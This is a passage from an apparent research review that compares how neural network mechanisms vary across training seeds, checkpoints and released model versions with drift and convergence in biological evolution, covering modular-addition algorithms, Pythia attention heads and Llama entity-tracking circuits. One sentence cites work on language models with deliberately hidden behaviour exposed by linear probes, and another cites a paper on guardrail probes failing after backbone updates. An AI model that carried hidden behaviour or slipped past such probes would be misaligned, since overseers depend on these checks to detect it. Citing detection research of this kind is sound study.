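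To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculated the score many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They then set a threshold *τ* that shuffled data would rarely exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25, for example, becomes about 0.07.

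Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On linear CKA, a common whole-pattern measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. On the nearest-neighbour measure, it stayed near 0.85. Better language models are therefore more similar to vision models in which inputs they place close together, but the evidence that they are also more similar in the distances between inputs is much weaker. The correlation of 0.45 is still positive, and they present their result as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation.

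Their analysis also helps to interpret the score of 0.16. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, unrelated representations would share about 1% of their neighbours in any one pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is well above that, even allowing somewhat for the choice of the best pair, but it still means that more than eight in ten neighbours differ between the models.

Researchers have since disagreed more about what the measures mean than about whether any similarity exists. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the competing measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so an apparent difference between local and global similarity may partly be a difference between relations and distances.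 In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) arrange the criteria in an ordered scheme and conclude that studies disagreed because they tested different criteria. They extend the scheme to separate training runs, where the training procedure and objective determine which criteria the runs reliably meet. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that networks represent the same reality, since they might share a spurious correlation.

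The main limitation of these measures for comparing mechanisms is that they do not examine circuits. Two networks could place the same pictures close together but use different computations to do it. Most of the comparisons also involve models that differ in architecture or data as well as in their random starting weights, so they vary much more at once than a study of seeds does.

### When and where 1-back heads appear

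Trott studied nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, or 36 models in all. He examined each model at 16 checkpoints, giving it sentences from ten English stories. For every attention head, he calculated the average share of attention that went from a token to the one immediately before it:

R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and A(i, i − 1) is the attention that token *i* gives to the previous token. A perfect 1-back head would score 1. Trott then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through training.

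In almost every model, the score rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve fitted to all 36 models accounted for 95% of the variation in their scores. The average correlation between two models' trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed 1-back attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks. Their trajectories also agreed more closely with those of other models, which Trott considers possibly consistent with the Platonic hypothesis.

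These correlations probably exaggerate the agreement, because any two curves that start low, rise once and then level off will correlate strongly. Trott also used few checkpoints after step 1,000, so small differences in timing after that would be hard to see. Even so, it is striking that all the models developed the behaviour so early in training and so close together.

The position of these heads was much less consistent than their timing. In the smallest model, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across the four sizes, there was some sign that attention to the previous token peaked in the middle layers, and it was generally weaker in later layers. When Trott used a different measure, which compared attention to the previous token with a token's attention to itself, the timing results were essentially the same but the position results were not.

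Trott did not test what the heads contribute to a model's predictions. A head can attend to the previous token without later layers using the information, and only an intervention such as ablation would show whether they do. The study is similar to the coral survey, which measured gene activity in two species without disturbing it. Of Trott's own five kinds of correspondence, the study found a good match in time and a poor one in place, but did not test function.

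### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers can examine mechanisms more fully in small networks that perform a single, well-defined task. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock face, so that 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12, and reported that different networks achieved perfect accuracy using different algorithms.

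Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The number *a* goes to the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* sets the angle between consecutive numbers. In the "clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found, the network adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. To do this it has to multiply, because

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb.

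In the "pizza" algorithm, the network instead averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can get the answer by identifying that line. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. This method needs absolute values, which ordinary network units can compute easily, rather than multiplication.

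The table shows both methods on a 12-hour clock, where each hour is 30° and 12 is at 0°.

| Pair | Correct sum | Clock: sum of angles | Pizza: direction of midpoint | Pizza: distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 30° | 15° | 0.26 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | None | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | None | 0 |

The first three pairs have midpoints on one line, since 15° and 195° are opposite directions from the centre. In the last two pairs, the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoints are exactly at the centre and the pizza method cannot tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8%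 of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

The weakness also gives researchers a way to tell the algorithms apart. For a possible answer *c*, the two methods give these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the second formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A pizza network's answers should therefore be less confident when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite, unlike a clock network's. Only one of the two example networks clearly showed this dependence. In that network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

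These two example networks differed in their attention as well as their seeds. The clock network had ordinary attention, while the pizza network gave every token the same fixed attention. But Zhong and colleagues report that solutions also varied with the random starting weights. They found more variety than just clocks and pizzas, since only about a third of their one-layer networks met their criterion for arranging the numbers in circles. They left most of the other solutions unexplained.

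Later work disputes whether the clock and the pizza are really different. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact version identifies a number from its remainders. Any number below 12, for instance, is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons responds to a set of evenly spaced answers. One group in a pizza network, for example, responds to answers about four apart. Other groups have other spacings, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups respond to.

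Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the two kinds of network in more detail. They start from the finding that a neuron in the first layer computes roughly the sum of two waves,

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the waves. If the two shifts are equal within each neuron, a group of neurons jointly encodes the midpoint used by the pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the group keeps *a* and *b* separate, and the possible inputs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The clock representation cannot arise from neurons of this kind under the paper's assumptions.

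Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and also downloaded the two examples that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both examples had the pizza pattern in the first layer, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in a group of neurons. The exception was a type of network that formed a torus. It receives the two numbers side by side instead of added or passed through attention, and Zhong and colleagues had not used it in this comparison. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that modular addition is no longer a counterexample to universality.

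That conclusion seems right for the first layer, but it depends on how much two networks may differ and still count as the same. The pizza pattern is a flattened torus, and the team treats both as one class, even though flattening discards some information about *a* and *b*. A shared pattern in the first layer also doesn't explain why the final scores depended on *a* − *b* in one example and not in the other. The evidence covers only one task, and mostly the same researchers wrote both of the later papers.

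The dispute resembles the one over sequential induction and the morphogen route in the vulva. In Hoyos and colleagues' model, a single network can produce both. In both fields, a claim that two systems use different mechanisms needs to specify the level of description, as a claim of homology does.

### Independent origin or drift?

Two networks trained from different random seeds do not descend from a shared trained network, so they lack the common ancestor that drift requires. If they perform the same task with different circuits, the closest biological comparison is the warning colours that evolved separately in the two *Heliconius* species. On this view, their circuits differ because they arose independently, rather than through drift.

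In a case of drift, researchers can ask which lineage changed and look for a redundant stage in between. They can't do this with two networks trained from different seeds, because there is no earlier mechanism from which either could have departed. There may not even be a path of small changes from one network to the other that preserves performance, just as Cotterell and Sharpe found that working gene networks can fall into disconnected clusters.

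Two related species may share a mechanism only because both inherited it from a common ancestor and kept it, but networks trained from different seeds have no such ancestor. If nine of these networks develop 1-back heads, something about the task, the data or the architecture must favour those heads. Nine fine-tuned copies of one model would be much weaker evidence, since all of them could have inherited the heads from their parent.

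Separate runs usually have the same architecture, data and objective, however, and these could constrain them much as common inheritance would. Huh and colleagues do not discuss drift, but their reasons for expecting convergence support this possibility. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so a network trained on more tasks has fewer options. They also argue that larger networks should come closer to the best representation, if there is one, and that training tends to favour simple solutions.

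Huh and colleagues also cite evidence that networks with the same architecture often reach the same region of weight space from different starting points, once one network's units are renumbered to match the other's. Where this is true, a series of small changes to the weights may connect two networks trained from different seeds after all, and the networks would resemble evolutionary relatives in that respect, which matters for drift.

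The reply can go further if training corresponds to development, as Kaznatcheev and Kording propose. Two networks trained from different seeds would then be like two animals with the same genes, because both developed from the same training recipe. Differences between them would be variation among clones, and drift would have to be a difference between two recipes that produce the same function. This alternative is coherent, but it changes what counts as an ancestor, because networks would inherit the recipe and no learned circuit would pass from one to another.

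Shared conditions explain why seeds resemble one another, and they can support predictions. Someone who trains a tenth seed of Pythia can reasonably expect 1-back attention to appear near step 1,000. But shared conditions reproduce only what the task, data or architecture favours. In Pythia, the timing of the 1-back heads varied less across seeds than their layer did. Inheritance also preserves arbitrary details, which is why biologists treat intricate similarities as evidence of common descent.

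Networks trained from different seeds also have no equivalent of *optix*, the inherited gene whose divergent control counts as drift in *Heliconius*. Before training, they share an architecture but no working parts. The reply therefore gives good reasons to expect similar mechanisms in separate runs, but not to call the differences between them drift.

The similarity of the mechanisms probably depends on the task. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to models that perform well on many tasks, and accept that special-purpose systems may not converge. Modular addition is a very narrow task, so finding that networks solve it with different algorithms would not count against their hypothesis. Such a finding would also be poor evidence about large language models, whose tasks may constrain them more tightly.

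Differences between seeds are useful even though they are not drift. When researchers compare separately trained models, using several seeds of each would show how much variation is ordinary, just as using several strains of each worm species does.

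## One network followed through training, and copies branched from it

Two copies branched from one checkpoint share a trained ancestor, unlike networks trained from different seeds. A network late in training also descends from an earlier version of itself. Drift is therefore possible in both cases. Training changes the weights at nearly every step, but the mechanism may stay the same.

### Two weights with a fixed product

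The smallest network that can drift has two weights. It multiplies its input by w1 and then multiplies the result by w2:

f(x) = w2 · w1 · x

Suppose the correct output is 6x. Any two weights whose product is 6 give this output exactly, and a network can move gradually from one such pair to another without making an error. The table compares two error-free networks with three ways of mixing them.

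| Network | w1 | w2 | Hidden value when x = 1 | Output when x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Average of A and B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| w1 from A, w2 from B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| w1 from B, w2 from A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

A and B compute the same function, but their parts are not interchangeable. The mismatch is smaller when the networks' weights are closer. If B's first weight were 2.2 instead of 6, the average would be wrong by only 0.2%, while the two exchanges would still be wrong by about 10%. Schiffman and Ralph's hybrids show the same pattern, with a small error in the first generation and a larger one in the second.

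Measuring the hidden value can distinguish A from B, but ablation cannot, because setting either weight to zero makes the output zero in both networks. In the terms used for gene networks, the difference is quantitative, since both networks use the same two parts at different strengths.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the same freedom in linear networks with one hidden layer of many units, where the weights are matrices W1 and W2. As in Schiffman and Ralph's gene networks, an invertible matrix Q can change the weights without affecting the output, here by replacing them with QW1 and W2Q⁻¹. In the small example, Q = 3 turns A into B.

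This freedom causes trouble for decoders, which are separate readouts that researchers fit to a network's hidden values to recover information from them. For network A, the right decoder multiplies the hidden value by 3. If A then moves to B, the old decoder gives 18, although the network still outputs 6 because its second weight has changed to match. Braun and colleagues moved larger networks at random among perfect solutions and found that a decoder fitted at the start soon failed. Their result shows that a decoder can fail on a later checkpoint even when the network has lost nothing, but it doesn't show that training moves networks in this way, because they imposed the random walk themselves.

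Nonlinear networks also have this freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 of the pictures formed an image of two elephants, without changing how it classified any picture in the training set.

They also looked for requirements that would limit this freedom. In linear networks, good performance on new data does not limit it enough to fix the representation, and neither does tolerance of noise in the input. Tolerance of noise in the weights does. In the two-weight example, adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight gives an expected squared error, at x = 1, of

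σ²(w1² + w2²) + σ⁴.

Ignoring the small last term, this is 13σ² for A and 37σ² for B. The minimum, 12σ², occurs when both weights are √6, or about 2.45. In larger linear networks, the same inputs have similar hidden values to each other in all of the most noise-tolerant solutions. The hidden values can still rotate together, which is enough to make an old decoder fail.

This is compatible with the biological finding that robustness makes drift easier, because that finding does not concern the most robust networks possible. Selection that permitted only maximum robustness would confine a lineage to the few networks that have it.

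### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have found a similar dissociation in animals, whose behaviour can stay the same while individual neurons gradually change how they respond to a stimulus or task. *Learning continually with representational drift* calls this representational drift only if the changes accumulate, which excludes temporary fluctuations such as those caused by attention.

Researchers have reported drift in rodents, monkeys, songbirds, humans and zebrafish. It is fastest in the hippocampus, which supports recent memories, and generally slower in the regions that handle early sensory processing and movement. But neural responses to location stay very stable in bats that fly fixed routes, and some neurons in monkeys respond to the same faces for months.

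The causes of drift are still uncertain. Synapses, the connections between neurons, form and disappear even when an animal is learning nothing. On its own, this turnover would eventually erase what the animal knows, so some other process must restore the function, much as compensation does in evolution. Learning something new may also alter neurons used for an older task, but the evidence conflicts. In one study of artificial networks, learning more tasks seemed to speed up drift, while in mice, exposure to new environments slowed it. Some apparent drift may also come from differences in the animal's sensations and movements, which are rarely identical on two occasions.

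The information in a large population of neurons often remains fairly stable even when single neurons drift. The random walk in Braun and colleagues' analysis is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a decoder would fail in a brain.

### Replaced heads in Pythia

Representational drift concerns a network's activity. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) instead studied circuits, the parts of a network that perform a task. They traced circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over training on 300 billion tokens. For each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

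Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be Mary. In the finished models, the circuit works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in some models by heads that detect repeated tokens, supply the information that John has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to direct later attention away from John.
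3. Name-mover heads copy Mary to the output, while copy-suppression heads make John less likely.

In the 160-million-parameter model, the heads that did these jobs changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as 12 after 11, changed similarly. The main one, head 9 in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training as head 0 in layer 11 showed more of it. The model's performance stayed steady.

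To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the heads of each type again at successive checkpoints and measured what share of the effect at each step passed through heads of the expected types. That share was above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads and generally above 50% for the other steps. It did not shift sharply when individual heads changed function, in this model or in larger ones. They conclude that the algorithm persisted while the heads carrying it out changed.

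This is qualitative drift under the definition for networks, because the heads changed while the algorithm was conserved. The evidence for conservation is good but incomplete. The researchers took the three steps from the finished model and then looked for them at earlier checkpoints. That test would reveal a weakening of the algorithm, but it would not describe a different algorithm operating at the same time, and a score just above 50% is compatible with there being one. The evidence that one successor head replaced the other comes from timing. Removing the old head shortly before the change would have shown whether the new one could already perform its function.

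How much a circuit changed also depended on the model and the task. Circuits in larger models generally kept more of their components from one checkpoint to the next. The circuit for choosing "he" or "she" to match a name changed considerably even late in training. Tigges and colleagues studied four simple tasks in one family of models, and they warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

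Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, extended this kind of work to other model families and longer training, though not to larger models. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. They used a crosscoder, which learns a single list of features for several checkpoints, so researchers can follow the same feature over time. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would harm the model's ability to match verbs to subjects, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect.

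Pythia's accuracy on this task rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then remained stable to 286 billion. The table shows how the importance of four features was divided among three checkpoints.

| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| The word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
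| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The last two checkpoints had similar accuracy but relied on different features. The feature for "man" lost almost all its importance and later regained it. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have missed this. The percentages show how an effect was divided, not how large it was, so 99% may be most of a small effect. The crosscoder also covered only one middle layer.

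In OLMo, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but activity in the middle layer kept changing up to 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues report that more general features gradually replaced those tied to particular tokens.

### Copies branched at different moments

A series of checkpoints resembles a line of ancestors. Two networks copied from one checkpoint and then trained separately are the closest counterpart to sister species. The following studies are about how training works, and the biological comparison is this report's addition.

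In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained image classifiers for a chosen number of steps and then made two copies of each. For the rest of training, the two copies saw the pictures in different random orders and with different random alterations. The researchers then measured the error at 30 points along the straight line between the copies' final weights. If the error never rose by as much as two percentage points along the line, they called the original network stable.

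| Network | Pictures | When copies first became stable | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | At the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photographs) | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

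When the copies separated at the very start of training, mixtures of their weights did no better than random guessing, except in LeNet. Mixtures did better when the copies branched later, because the network had developed further before the split. The shorter time left for the copies to diverge doesn't explain the improvement, since the results barely changed when Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full course of training after the split.

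Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the random differences in training, so their copies saw the same pictures in the same order and differed only by a small change to the weights. In a ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start made the copies diverge so far that averaging their weights no longer gave a working network. Similarly small changes made after only 0.5% of training had much less effect.

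A failed average does not prove that two copies compute different functions. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other, without success, and took this as a sign of real functional differences. But networks A and B compute the same function and their average still fails, even though each has only one hidden unit and so nothing to reorder. Combining the outputs of two copies improved accuracy more when the copies' hidden representations were less alike. This is better evidence of functional differences, because such a gain requires the copies to make different mistakes.

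Two copies can differ even when averaging their weights produces a network that performs well. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) compared two networks fine-tuned from the same released weights. Accuracy fell by at most about 0.7 percentage points along the line between their weights, but the two networks disagreed on 8.3% of decisions. The averaged network, at the midpoint of that line, disagreed with each of them on just over 4%, so the change from one to the other was gradual.

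A successful average also doesn't prove common descent. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight-line averaging typically needs either shared early training or reordered neurons. But *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that averaging separately trained networks without reordering is much more likely to work when the networks are wider.

It is also unclear whether longer pretraining keeps descendants compatible. *Diffract* (2026) trained copies of language models with 1 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on different material, such as mathematics and general text. After 20 billion tokens of pretraining, averages of the copies performed worse than a simple mix of the copies' own scores would predict. After 4 trillion tokens, averages of the 1-billion-parameter copies performed slightly better than predicted, and those of the 7-billion-parameter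 copies clearly better. But Kwok and colleagues found that in BERT, an early language model from Google, and in OLMo, fine-tuning on some tasks was more sensitive to small changes after longer pretraining. The two studies used different tests, so both results could be correct.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The experiments on averaging show little about what the copies learned. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier added on top.

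On the standard test, MNLI, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions. McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, to find out whether the copies understood sentence structure or used a shortcut, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The table shows accuracy on some of the questions where this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

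| Type of sentence | Example of a false implication | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra noun after "and" | "The doctors saw the athlete and the judge" implies "The athlete saw the judge" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Extra noun after a preposition | "The tourist by the manager saw the artists" implies "The artists saw the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
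| Passive | "The student was stopped by the doctor" implies "The student stopped the doctor" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The copies differed widely on three of these types, but nearly all failed on the passive, so how much they varied depended on the type, even though they shared an ancestor and training data. The result resembles cryptic variation in *Caenorhabditis* worms, where animals that look alike respond differently to the same disturbance.

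In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the weights of the same 100 copies, which McCoy and colleagues had not looked inside. They tested networks along the straight lines between the copies' weights, as Frankle and colleagues had done, and found that the copies formed two groups. Averaging weights within a group produced networks that still worked on MNLI, but performance dropped along the lines between groups. The larger group was sensitive to sentence structure, while the smaller one behaved more as if word order did not matter.

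Juneja and colleagues followed the copies as they trained on a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes moved into the larger one, while those well inside either group became more firmly settled there. Longer training would therefore not have brought all the copies into one group. Juneja and colleagues also found that the two groups of MNLI copies differed somewhat in accuracy on MNLI itself, so the copies were only approximately equal even on the standard test.

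*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compared the copies' internal representations, partly by joining layers of one copy to layers of another. This comparison separated the groups using ordinary MNLI sentences, without the special test.

These copies have a common ancestor, but they are not a clear example of drift because pretrained BERT could not yet do the task. Each copy acquired the ability separately, using parts they had all inherited, which biologists call parallel evolution. A clear test of drift would start from a checkpoint that already performs the task, train two copies further on different data, confirm that both still perform it, and ablate the same heads in each.

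*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows how researchers could also swap parts between such copies. In each of two language models, Tulu and OLMo, the experiment ran the same questions through related checkpoints and transferred the attention patterns of chosen layers from one checkpoint to the other. When the patterns came from a band of middle layers, the score for how much of the behaviour moved with them was about 0.72 in Tulu and 0.61 in OLMo. But two sets of randomly chosen layers in Tulu scored almost as well because they happened to include a layer that also carried the behaviour, so, as with the sea squirts, a successful transplant could not locate the difference without controls.

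### Gradient descent and natural selection

Training and evolution can both change a mechanism while its function persists. In evolution, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and selection acts on a population of variants. Gradient descent instead changes a single network. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the network's error, then adjusts all the weights at once to reduce the error.

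The two-weight network shows what this means for drift. If the correct output for an input x is y, the error is ½(w1w2x − y)². Write g for (w1w2x − y)x and η for the size of a training step. Each step then changes the weights as follows:

w1 → w1 − ηg·w2

w2 → w2 − ηg·w1

Once the network fits the data perfectly, g is zero and the weights stop changing. A population at the same point would keep mutating, and small changes that left the product close to 6 could spread by chance.

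Even when the weights move, gradient descent restricts where they can go. Substituting the two updates into w1² − w2² shows that each step multiplies this quantity by 1 − η²g², so very small steps barely change it. If the correct product changes from 6 to 10 and later back to 6, network A moves from (2, 3) to about (2.79, 3.58) and then returns to (2, 3). A population could get back to 6 through many different combinations of mutations, and two populations would probably take different ones.

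If the data are noisy, g keeps fluctuating and w1² − w2² slowly shrinks towards zero. Networks A and B would then both approach (√6, √6), the solution that best tolerates noise in the weights. So in this example ordinary training, unlike a random walk, makes the two networks more alike. Real networks can move in far more directions, and the changes in Pythia show that they don't simply settle. But a consistent trend during training may come from the training method itself, even if it doesn't affect the function.

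Some conclusions do not depend on how a system changes. Many sets of weights can perform the same function, and parts from two working systems may fail when combined. Braun and colleagues' results about which solutions exist hold regardless of how a network reached its weights.

Conclusions about the speed and order of change depend on whether a system evolves or is trained. Estimates of drift based on population size do not apply to a single network. An evolving lineage has to survive every generation, so on the neutral route a replacement must be in place before the old part is lost. A network can get worse during training and recover later, and a single training step can weaken one head while strengthening another. The two successor heads in Pythia may therefore have swapped roles without the redundant stage seen in the simulated plants.

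Compensation should also be faster in training than in evolution, because a population has to wait for a suitable mutation, while gradient descent calculates a repair as soon as the error appears. This applies only to functions that the training data exercise, since the others produce no error to correct.

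## Comparisons between released model versions

Researchers who study checkpoints from one training run know how each checkpoint descends from the last. When they compare released models, they may have only the developer's description, which may not include how one version relates to the next.

### Three relations between versions

A developer may fine-tune two versions from the same base model, for example one for conversation and one for mathematics. It may also continue training a checkpoint of an earlier version, for instance on newer or longer texts, or start again from random weights and keep only the product name.

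Versions that share a base model or a checkpoint inherit weights from it, so a difference in how they perform the same task could be drift. A version trained from scratch inherits no weights from its predecessor, so comparing the two is like comparing networks trained from different seeds, except that the architecture and data have probably changed too.

A model's name can be misleading about its descent. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 800,000 samples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, a technique called distillation (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Its weights therefore descend from Llama rather than R1, even though its name suggests a small version of R1.

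Developers usually release a new version because it behaves differently. If a chat model refuses a request that its base model would have answered, one would expect a new refusal circuit, which isn't drift because the behavior has changed too. Researchers therefore have to measure both versions' performance on the task, using the same prompts, before they can interpret a difference in mechanism.

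### Documented and inferred lineage

The model card, a description that the developer publishes with the weights, is the main record of an open model's descent. Tsatsos relied on model cards to match four base models with their descendants.

Configuration files, which list a network's dimensions, can partially check whether one model version was trained from another. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared these files for pairs of public checkpoints. Both checkpoints in each pair had the same number of layers and the same hidden activation size. In two pairs the maximum text length had grown from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, and in another the vocabulary had grown from 32,000 to 32,768. These changes are compatible with further training of the same weights. But matching dimensions don't prove descent, because a developer can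 train a network of the same shape from scratch.

The activations themselves are better evidence. Tsatsos compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Models that had undergone only reinforcement learning scored at least 0.9998 against their base models, and distilled models scored 0.79 to 0.96. Networks trained separately should not match like this, since each develops its own arbitrary internal coordinates. Tsatsos cites earlier work on models with deliberately hidden behaviour. In that work, a direction that exposed the behaviour in one model also did so in models with the same base, but not in models with a different base.

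Outsiders can't run any of these checks when a developer keeps the weights private. *PhyloLM* builds family trees from outputs alone and was designed to work without information about training. Its trees covered 111 open and 45 closed models and reproduced known relationships satisfactorily. However, a tree-building algorithm will connect any set of models, including ones with no common ancestor. Distillation could also mislead the algorithm by making a model's outputs resemble those of a teacher whose weights the model never inherited. An inferred tree of closed models is therefore a hypothesis that only their developers can confirm.

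### Entity tracking in Llama-7B and its descendants

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of a circuit across released versions. It compares Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it. Each prompt placed seven objects in seven lettered boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and the model had to name the object in one of the boxes. Guessing among the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

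In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps:

1. Structure-reader heads gather information where the prompt first mentions the box.
2. Position-detector heads work out where in the list the object appeared.
3. Position-transmitter heads carry this position to the end of the prompt.
4. Value-fetcher heads use the position to find the object and retrieve it.

The evidence for the first step is weaker because it comes only from where those heads attend. For the middle steps, the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt into another. In the first prompt, the question was about the third box, which held a computer. In the second, the question was about the first box, and the objects listed were a document, a pot and a cross. The copied outputs pushed the model towards answering "cross", the third object in the second prompt, so they evidently carried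 an object's position rather than its name.

The team then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and ablated all the others.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with few trainable weights | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights trainable | 82% | 72% |

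Random sets of the same number of heads had almost zero accuracy. Vicuna is the clearest case of conservation, because it performs the task about as well as Llama and Llama's circuit accounts for nearly all of Vicuna's performance.

In Goat and FLoat, the old heads recover 88% or 89% of the model's accuracy, but they account for only six or seven of the 16 percentage points that each model gained over Llama. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the search in these two models, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Because the models had become better at the task, the larger circuits reflect an improved function rather than drift, in which the mechanism changes while the function is conserved.

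Keeping the old heads and silencing the rest shows that the old heads are sufficient, but not that they are still necessary. A fine-tuned model could have both the old circuit and a new one, as in the middle stage of the A and B example. The second search makes this less likely for Goat and FLoat, because it found the old heads again.

### Moving activity between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching:

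1. Give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompt.
2. Record the outputs of one group of heads in the fine-tuned model.
3. Run the base model again, but replace the outputs of its matching heads with the recorded values.
4. Let the base model's remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and for each group of heads.

The heads are easy to match because the fine-tuned model inherited their numbering. Patching the value-fetcher heads alone raised Llama's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Patching the position-transmitter heads also raised it well above normal. The base model could therefore use signals from fine-tuned models, even though fine-tuning might have changed how those models encode information.

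Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers and the positional information they receive. The result for the value fetchers is hard to interpret because their outputs already contain the retrieved object. Patching them may therefore just copy the fine-tuned model's answer into Llama, including any improvement from earlier steps. The result for the position transmitters is more informative because Llama's own heads still had to retrieve the object.

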